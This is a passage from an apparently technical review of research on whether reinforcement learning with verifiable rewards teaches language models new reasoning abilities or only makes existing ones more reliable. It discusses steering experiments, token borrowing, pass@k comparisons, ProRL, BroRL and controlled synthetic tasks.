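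Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the decision to use it. They proceeded in three stages:

1. They recorded a trained model's internal activity as it reasoned and used a small neural network to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind of step, they found a steering vector, a pattern that makes the base model more likely to take that step when added to its internal activity.
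3. They ran both models together. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add, and the base model then wrote the token.

The experiments included four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that had only been pretrained. Steering these base models recovered an average of about 76% of the gain across three mathematics benchmarks, with steering applied to roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, the average recovery was only about 11%. That average appears to include QwQ-32B, which was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning.

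The clearest comparison uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering based on a model trained by reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the trained model itself. Steering based on a distilled model, which scored 97.5%, raised it only from 61.0% to 66.4%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, whereas distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the smaller gain may instead arise because their steering vectors capture distilled models less well.

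Recovery also varied widely around the 76% average. For the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, it was 88% and 94% on grade-school word problems but only 49% to 60% on the two harder benchmarks, which leaves 40% to 51% of the gain on those benchmarks unexplained.

Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the models, for which the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on two benchmarks. Recovery fell to between 20% and 28% when they chose the kind of step at random, and below zero when they replaced the vectors with random ones. The choice of step, which comes from the trained model, evidently matters. They also fitted the vectors to predict the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors are not purely the base model's own patterns.

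Even so, a handful of fixed vectors can hardly contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, though it doesn't show that the model could choose the right step by itself. If solving a problem depends on noticing that a result needs checking, learning when to check may be a large part of learning to solve it.

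### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures how much RLVR changes a model's next-token probabilities. The probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions in one trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, and at more than 83% in a version trained with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

The paper then tests whether the few changed positions account for the improvement. The base model wrote answers to AIME 2024 problems, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. Fewer than 4% of tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy rose from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Putting a small share of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to roughly the base model's level.

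Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule. At each position, they compared the most probable next token for each model. Where the two differed, they used the trained model's token, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of tokens, and pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the RL gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the rule recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models from two families.

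They also tested whether it mattered which model supplied the token. A control started with "Alright" and used the same rule, but inserted the base model's most probable token wherever the models disagreed. Pass@1 was 14.74%, so most of the improvement beyond the opening depended on the trained model's tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce those choices with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking a result, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. But when they forced the base model to write "Wait" where it would otherwise start a new section after a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.48%. Inserting the word without regard to the argument seems to interrupt good reasoning more often than it corrects bad reasoning.

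### Coverage with borrowed tokens

With larger numbers of attempts, the combined system solved more problems than either model alone. The table shows results for the 120 AIME problems in a separate run:

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 61.64 |
| Trained model | 19.77 | 39.41 | 61.40 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98 | 41.69 | 67.50 |

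The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts. Using some of the trained model's tokens in the base model's answers keeps nearly all of the pass@1 improvement without this loss at large k. Taking 92% of complete answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave about the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of only 61.45%. The useful changes from reinforcement learning can therefore be partly separated from the accompanying loss of variety.

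The combined system's lead of 6.1 points over the trained model at 256 attempts amounts to about seven problems, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. The interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Some of the lead over the trained model may also come from lucky guesses, because Zhang and colleagues graded only final answers, and the combined system's answers varied slightly more (an average of 8.8 different answers per problem in 16 attempts, against 8.0). The combined system also runs both models at every token, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

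### What the borrowed tokens contain

Changing 4% of tokens could be enough to add an ability. Answers in this experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 tokens from the trained model. If each of those settled a choice between just two equally likely continuations, together they would carry 250 bits of information. Picking out one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers takes about ten bits, so the trained model's tokens could convey the entire answer many times over. A much stronger model could probably help a weak one in the same way, and that would not show that the weak model had the ability all along.

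Some borrowed tokens do seem to prompt reasoning that the base model can complete. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of whole-number pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117, but the base model never gave it in 16 attempts. In one answer with borrowed tokens, the total had reached 118 when the trained model supplied "Wait" in place of a new section heading. The base model then wrote most of the text that checked for overlap and subtracted the duplicate. However, the trained model supplied 84 of the answer's 2,085 tokens, and the base model's 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%.

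Other borrowed tokens supply mathematical content. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary words, many of them changes in wording, but about five per answer changed a number. In one geometry problem, the base model would have given a length as 0, and the trained model changed it to 6. Such a correction may give the base model a result it could not have worked out.

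The positions where RL changes the base model's output are easier to recover from the base model than the tokens it prefers there. A small classifier could find the places where training had changed the probabilities most, using only the base model's confidence and the position in the text. Given one such place and one other, it ranked them correctly up to 98% of the time. But applying power sampling only at these places gave a pass@1 of 9.84%, no better than ordinary sampling.

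This seems to contradict Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that training teaches a model when to use its abilities, but the two findings overlap, because replacing a heading with "Wait" is both a choice of token and a decision that the argument needs checking. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating the two by having the trained model supply only words such as "Wait" while the base model writes everything else. Recovering most of the gain this way would support Venhoff and colleagues' account.

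For now, the 35% gained from a fixed opening is better evidence of elicitation than the 90.5% gained from borrowed tokens, because the opening word, "Alright", contains no mathematics. The 90.5% shows that the useful changes are concentrated in a few places, but it doesn't establish that the base model could have made them itself. The same caution applies to sparse changes in a model's dispositions.

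## Longer and broader RL training

Many of the experiments so far trained models only on mathematics, often for just a few hundred steps. If reinforcement learning creates abilities slowly, or mainly on tasks that pretraining barely covered, those experiments would have missed them. In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL, a recipe for longer training on a much wider range of tasks. ProRL claimed that this training led a small model to solutions entirely absent from the original model. It reported that on some tasks the original model failed no matter how many times it was sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time.

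### How ProRL works

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Abilities that ProRL elicited may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's answers and not from pretraining. NVIDIA's technical report on the model, *Scaling Up RL*, describes about 136,000 training problems in five domains:

| Domain | Problems | Reward |
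|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong |
| Coding | 24,000 | Share of tests passed |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Graded score |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Graded score |

The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of about 100 kinds of task, each with a program that generates problems and checks answers. Graded rewards matter for hard problems because they let GRPO learn from a group of rollouts even if none fully succeeds. For example, code that passes three of ten tests scores higher than code that passes none.

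The researchers used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, a high sampling temperature and a loose upper clipping limit to keep entropy up. They also penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, with a strength β of 0.0001. In theory, a penalty this weak rules out almost nothing, since the optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000). But the penalty grew as the model moved away from the reference, until it made up much of each update and progress slowed. The researchers then restarted the optimizer and replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so that nothing in the objective pulled the model back towards its starting point.

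ProRL trained its model in eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. The researchers reset the reference model when validation scores fell or levelled off, and often changed something else at the same time. They added the instruction-following data in the third run, penalized answers that never ended in the fourth, doubled the rollouts to 32 in the sixth, and allowed longer answers in the eighth. A second version of the model reached 3,000 steps. Because so much changed between runs, ProRL cannot show what training length contributed by itself. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks used for the reported results, which may have inflated the gains somewhat.

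The first version's average score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain is hard to interpret because some of it came from learning where to write the answer. The starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra puzzles, and the researchers found that it consistently put its answers in a box instead of between the tags the instructions asked for. The same problem could make a starting model appear to fail a task at every attempt when it can solve it.

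A low starting score did not guarantee a large gain. The trained model often made little progress on puzzles about abstract patterns, code, cognition and games. The researchers attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

### Pass@k on individual tasks

The plotted results behind ProRL's strongest claim stop at 256 attempts per problem, which is too few to rule out a success rate of about 1% on any single problem. The evidence is much stronger if a model fails every attempt on every problem in a task. With 100 test problems, that would be 25,600 failures, which would put the average success rate below about 0.012%.

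Wu and colleagues tested the first version of ProRL on Reasoning Gym with up to 16,384 attempts per problem, focusing on tasks that its developers had identified as hard for the starting model. On nine tasks, both ProRL and the starting model eventually solved every problem. One of these was a hard version of graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. ProRL solved 96% of these puzzles at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training made the model much more reliable without changing which puzzles it could solve.

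On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plot. These were one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning task about moving boxes, and a version of graph colouring with 20 points. These results are the best evidence in the retest that long training made new problems solvable.

The solvable set shrank on three other tasks. In leg counting, where the model adds up the legs of a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% of problems on the first attempt and the starting model solved 4%. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. The starting model also overtook ProRL with more attempts on a task about family relationships and one about powers of numbers. Luck may explain part of these reversals, since the name of a family relationship is usually a single word that a model can guess. The starting model also solved 93.3%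 of AIME 2024 mathematics problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with ProRL's 83.3%, but lucky guesses make AIME scores hard to interpret with that many attempts.

Across all the benchmarks, both versions of ProRL lost more than three times as many problems as they gained. Four of Wu's coauthors had also worked on ProRL, so the retest is not an independent replication, but that overlap hardly explains a result that counts against the earlier claim.

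### Chains of familiar steps

In the earlier example of a 20-step task, training made a very rare success frequent without adding any new steps. The same can happen when the starting model has no measured successes. If it gets each of the 20 steps right 10% of the time, it completes the task on average once in 10^20 attempts, which no experiment could detect. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%. Critics of ProRL therefore object that going from no measured successes to frequent success does not show that the model learned a new way to solve the problem.

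The same arithmetic applies to less extreme cases. If each hard graph-colouring puzzle took 20 equally difficult steps, 12% accuracy on the puzzles would correspond to about 90% accuracy per step, and 96% to about 99.8%.

One answer to this objection is that reliably chaining steps is itself an ability. A long solution may require skills that can't be tested on single steps, such as keeping track of earlier results or noticing that one of them was wrong. The same change counts as creation when measured on whole solutions and as elicitation when measured on single steps, so a claim about new abilities is ambiguous unless the level is specified.

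The objection also leaves out how training could produce such a change. With right-or-wrong rewards, a task that the model completes once in 10^20 attempts never earns a reward, so the model has to become more reliable somewhere else first. Shorter tasks that use the same steps could make this possible. The table gives the chance of completing tasks of different lengths:

| Success rate per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
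|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If a model's success rate is 10% per step, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing a correct answer to a two-step task, which is enough for learning to begin. Once the rate per step reaches 50%, five-step tasks start to produce rewards, and at 80% even 20-step tasks do. Training on a wide range of difficulties could therefore teach a model to solve hard problems that it would never learn to solve by training on those problems alone. Partial credit would help in the same way.

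### A per-step test

Researchers could find out which description fits by measuring the starting model's success rate at each step. They would need problems that the starting model never solves and the trained model often does, preferably puzzles where a program can check every intermediate state. They would give the starting model a correct solution up to a given step and sample the next step many times.

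If the starting model takes every step correctly at least 10% of the time, training has probably made the model more reliable at steps it could already take. If it fails one step 3,000 times in a row, its success rate on that step is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the step is a good candidate for a new ability. Researchers should also check several different correct solutions, because a model that cannot continue one solution may still be able to solve the problem another way.

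A second measurement would test the claim about chaining. Suppose the starting model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time when someone else has written the earlier ones. If steps succeed or fail independently, it should complete the whole task about 36% of the time. If it manages only 1%, it must lack something that the single-step tests supplied, such as a reliable record of its own progress. If training then raised the whole-task rate from 1% to 36% without changing the single-step rates, it would have improved the model's chaining.

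The text given to the model needs to be chosen carefully because a correct partial solution can reveal the plan, as can tokens borrowed from a trained model. Comparing prefixes from the trained model with equally correct ones from an ordinary puzzle-solving program would help show how much the wording reveals.

Perplexity can't replace this test. On the OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, Wu and colleagues found that the starting model had a perplexity of 1.41 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That corresponds to an average probability of about 71% per token (the geometric mean), so most of the text was easy to predict. But the average also includes harmless differences in wording, and it could hide one crucial step that the starting model would almost never take.

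### Hundreds of rollouts per problem

With more rollouts per problem, training is more likely to find a rare solution. ProRL's scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, so *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training that model with 512.

Their theoretical argument concerns a single update to the probabilities of the next token, where some tokens are correct and the rest are not. The change in the total probability of a correct token is

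ΔQ₊ = (η/N) [ (R₊ − S) Q₋ A + (S − R₋) Q₊ B + S (Q₊ U₋ − Q₋ U₊) ]

Here N is the number of samples, η is the learning rate, and R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens. Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums over the unsampled ones. S is the sum of each sampled token's reward times its probability.

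The first two terms cannot lower the total probability of correct tokens, but the third can. Suppose one correct token has probability 0.6, another has 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over many wrong tokens. If the only sample is the second correct token and its reward is 1, S is 0.1. The first term is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0027, and the third is about −0.1 × 0.3 × 0.36 = −0.0108. The total probability of correct tokens falls even though the sample was correct, because the update lowers the probability of unsampled tokens, especially the most likely one, which here is also correct.

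With more samples, fewer important tokens go unsampled. A token with a 1% probability has about an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues found that drawing enough samples kept every correct token from losing probability.

The result covers only one update to one set of probabilities, not how updates from one problem can lower the success rate on another through shared parameters. The earlier experiments identified this effect as a likely cause of lost problems. More rollouts could still limit it, because a rare solution that appears in the batch can receive some reinforcement.

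Liu and colleagues compared BroRL with continued ProRL training on the same hardware. Scores are in percent:

| Training | Rollouts | Extra steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL at 3,000 steps | 16 | 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, continued | 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 512 | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL | 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

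BroRL did better in slightly less time, partly because generating answers in large groups used the hardware more efficiently, producing 72.4 answers per second instead of 36.5. The share of answers that training could use, which were those in groups with mixed results, also rose from 41% to 62%.

The improvement is small, however. Over more than 10,000 problems and with equal computing time, BroRL's pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher than that of continued ProRL. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷), but the test only accounts for variation between problems, so repeating the training could change the result. The two methods also differed in more than the number of rollouts, since BroRL used 128 problems per step instead of 512 and a higher learning rate to suit its larger batches.

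Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. The continued gains modestly support this. But the comparison uses pass@1, so it doesn't show whether BroRL let the model solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. On some benchmarks neither method improved consistently, and the researchers suspect that 512 rollouts were too few for the harder problems. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, all 512 rollouts will fail about 60% of the time.

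### A small amount of teacher help

If no affordable number of rollouts contains a correct answer, someone else can supply one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a few solutions from a teacher model. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. They sample up to 256 answers per training problem, three times over, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
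2. They choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails to solve in 256. They fine-tune the model on the teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems.
3. They run ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties, chosen so that enough problems still produce some correct rollouts.

After three rounds the model has imitated about 60 teacher solutions. The second stage is distillation, though on a tiny scale next to the 800,000 answers that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The table shows average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, calculated from the published scores:

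| Starting model | Before training (%) | Plain RLVR (%) | Curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues report that models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed. Their totals imply that the trained models failed only 38 problems that the starting models had solved, whereas losses exceeded gains in Wu and colleagues' counts. Cai and colleagues' counts are approximate because the published scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but their count lists 86. Without that model, the gains are 173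 and the losses 33.

A more serious problem is that some models scored very low before training. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' solutions, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems at the first attempt. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3%. Scores that low suggest many answers ran past a length limit or had the wrong format. If so, some of the gains may come from learning to finish and format answers, which a model could learn from 60 examples much more easily than new mathematics.

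The main comparison includes only the starting model, plain RLVR and the full curriculum, so it cannot separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing better training problems. Training on the same problems without the teacher would show how much reinforcement learning achieved by itself.

### Time, novelty and data

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training time explains the conflicting results. On this account, early training exploits solutions the model already favours, which can narrow the set of problems it can solve, and prolonged training then explores less likely solutions and widens that set.

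The runs that tracked individual problems show the opposite order. Losses increasingly offset early gains in Chen and colleagues' 20-epoch training and Wu and colleagues' 300-step run. In the latter, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Neither experiment used ProRL's reference resets or its mix of tasks, and each used fewer steps or less varied data than ProRL. They do show that training longer with an ordinary recipe is not enough to widen the set of problems a model can solve.

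ProRL's two versions fit neither pattern well. Relative to the starting model, the later version gained 12 more problems than the first and also lost 12 more.

Wu and colleagues' results do not show that reinforcement learning creates more on unfamiliar tasks, at least when mathematics is compared with everything else. Of the problems the starting model had failed, the second ProRL model solved 9 of 136 in mathematics (6.6%) and 39 of 705 elsewhere (5.5%). Newly solved problems made up a larger share of its successes outside mathematics (3.6%, compared with 0.7% in mathematics), but the starting model had already solved most of the mathematics problems, so few were left to gain. Of the problems the starting model had solved, the ProRL model failed 9.8% outside mathematics and 4.4% in mathematics. These broad categories may hide an effect of novelty on particular tasks, such as the three where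 ProRL kept its lead.

In *Table-R1*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to answer questions about data tables, a domain that RLVR experiments rarely cover. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On WTQ, a test of short questions about tables, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 79.8%. Pass@k was higher after training at every k they tried, both on WTQ and on a second test, HiTab.

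However, they tested only up to k = 32, and in several other experiments the curves crossed only at larger k. Yang and colleagues describe the result as wider reasoning within a small sampling budget. Like the rise in pass@96 that Havrilla and colleagues reported, it is evidence against early narrowing but does not show that the ability is new.

Another of their results shows how easily better formatting can look like better reasoning. When they trained a purely pretrained Llama model, its accuracy on TabFact rose from 21.2% to 50.3%. TabFact asks whether a table supports or refutes a claim, so random guessing would score about 50%. The model had apparently learned to give one of the two permitted answers, but it showed no sign of being able to tell which was right.

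The third candidate is the data a model has seen before reinforcement learning begins. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the puzzles on which ProRL made little progress may need additional fine-tuning data, because the model lacks the skills to get started. Cai and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but support it only weakly, because the starting scores were low. A clean test would train the same model on the same problems with ProRL's recipe, with and without a small set of worked examples, then compare both versions with the starting model at large k. If extra steps and rollouts eventually allowed the version without examples to solve the same problems as the other, exploration would be the limit. If it stayed behind however long it trained, the model would need something it could not get from its own attempts.

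## Controlled tasks where the base model's skills are known

When reinforcement learning enables a model to solve a new kind of problem, the model may have learned the method during that training or may have already seen it in pretraining. On ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, nobody can tell which. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning to this uncertainty, because the contents of large pretraining datasets are unknown. Sampling the base model more often doesn't settle the question, since a model can fail thousands of times at a problem even if the method was in its pretraining data.

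Some researchers invent tasks that no pretraining text could contain, or pretrain small models on data they generate themselves, so that they know which skills a model had before reinforcement learning.

### Composing invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_2. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, each function's code and had it work out the output for various strings. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct answers, so that it had to remember what each function did.

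Only after this did they apply RLVR, on problems that named the functions without defining them. The model wrote 16 rollouts per problem and earned a reward only for the right final string. One test problem was

func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

Here func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves "htk". Then func_14 doubles each letter to give "hhttkk", and func_10 capitalizes every second letter, so the correct answer is "hHtTkK". Before reinforcement learning, the model applied only one function and answered "hToEk".

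In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on single functions raised a model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from 5% to around 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on problems that deep. The researchers built the test problems from functions they had left out of the training pairs, so the model could not have memorized the combinations.

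If a model gets single functions right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. The model trained on single functions fell far short of that, so it lacked the ability to chain them. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than a third. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

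Whether the pass@k gap narrowed with more attempts depended on depth. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up, as it does on many natural benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that gains like this do not show up on ordinary benchmarks because base models can already solve most of the problems, so reinforcement learning provides little incentive to learn anything new.

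On problems with three functions, though, the change is partly elicitation, because the starting model already solved about 5% of them. Some of that 5% may be luck. One of the 25 functions reverses the order of words and another removes everything except letters. Both leave a single word unchanged, so a model that ignores them still gets the right answer. The evidence for creation is stronger on problems with five functions, which the starting model rarely solved.

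Training on pairs may also have restored an ability that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed. Llama's original training data must have included nested function calls in ordinary code, but the researchers then fine-tuned it on many problems with exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Testing the original model on nested functions with their code visible would show how well it could compose functions before that fine-tuning.

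The new ability carried over to Countdown, a task in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on string problems only to train a model that already knew the string functions and the basics of Countdown. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was 17% before this training, 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training on single functions and pairs. A model that had the same string training but didn't know the basics of Countdown failed completely. Learning to compose evidently helps with a new task only if the model knows that task's basics.

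### Why imitation did worse

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. In each of several rounds, the model answers the training problems and then learns to imitate its own correct answers. The model reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples, so practice on composed problems was not enough by itself.

Fine-tuning on better worked examples does not close the gap either. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same string functions but fine-tuned a model on correct reasoning for two- and three-function problems. The model then solved 83% of the three-function combinations it had trained on but only 22% of new ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new ones to 55%.

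Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied a task where a program can classify every step. They pretrained a model from scratch on simple rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, which was often too few to apply the rules one at a time. With reinforcement learning, the model learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid.

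GRPO can weed out invalid shortcuts because it also learns from wrong answers. Suppose that n of a group's G answers are correct, and that a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO's push towards the shortcut is then proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

In a group of 16 answers with four correct, a shortcut that appears in one correct answer and six wrong ones gets a net weight of 1/4 − 6/12 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, so it trains the model to copy the shortcut along with the rest of the correct answer.

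On the 32 hardest problems, the pretrained model had no successes in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems this hard within 16 attempts. The token limit explains part of the difference, since a model that has learned every rule can still run out of tokens. But the shorter method was new, because the pretraining data contained only single rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, a task closer to ordinary language-model use.

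### Starting from no successes

In most of these experiments, the starting model occasionally solved the training problems, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried problems on which the starting model had no measured successes. Some problems in DELTA, their collection of generated programming problems, are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The player builds a factory from parts that remove a colour from the front of the tape and others that add one to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories, so no model could have seen programs written in it, and they explained its rules in the prompt.

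In the most closely studied group of problems, a factory has to accept tapes that contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. Its average success rate was therefore probably below about 0.02%, although its rate on any one problem could have been as high as 2.3%.

Ordinary GRPO therefore made no progress. Sun and colleagues instead began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The gains levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no programs passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed all the tests. Fewer than 1% did so for about 450 steps, after which the success rate rose abruptly. The finished model solved the whole test set.

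Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for a network that suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples. But the model may be learning even while the curve is flat. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a working program about every 13 steps. If the rate started at 0.005% and doubled every 60 steps, it would still be below 1% after 450 steps but would approach 50% about 350 steps later. A graph of this would show a long plateau followed by a jump.

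The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure the starting model practically never produced. It doesn't show that a right-or-wrong reward could have done so, because the model also got partial credit, which gave higher rewards to failed programs that were closer to working. The model may also have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language, since solving Manufactoria puzzles resembles constructing finite automata, simple machines taught in computer science courses.

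Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but only if the problems were similar enough. A model that first learned to match colour patterns went on to master the sequence problems, but one that first learned to read colours as binary digits did not, even though those problems are about as difficult. On a harder group of problems, PREPEND, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

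### Which kinds of transfer failed

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on different problems, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon. They trained it on basic versions of six kinds of problem, each with one feature such as gravity or a rotating container. The starting model already solved some of these, so training needed no partial credit. These are the success rates afterwards:

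| Test problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic difficulty | 70–85 |
| Same kinds, easy | 50–75 |
| Same kinds, medium | 15–50 |
| Same kinds, hard | under 10 |
| Several unseen combinations of two features | 60–70 |
| Motion of a new type, such as perfectly repeating paths | near 0 |

The model could put familiar features together but could not find the different approach that a new type of motion requires.

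The success with combinations differs from an earlier result in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), another set of generated problems, reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training never rewarded combining skills. But Sun and colleagues didn't reward it either, since each of their training problems had only one feature. Their explanation is that programmers can often merge two parts of a simulation as separate pieces of code, while a combined mathematics problem may need a new idea. Rewarding combinations of skills may therefore be necessary only for some tasks.

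### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue had the most complete control over what their models learned in pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem requires a known number of operations, and a program checks every step as well as the answer, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps doesn't count.

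Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to 200,000 problems from one of several ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128:

| Operations in the test problems | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
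| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

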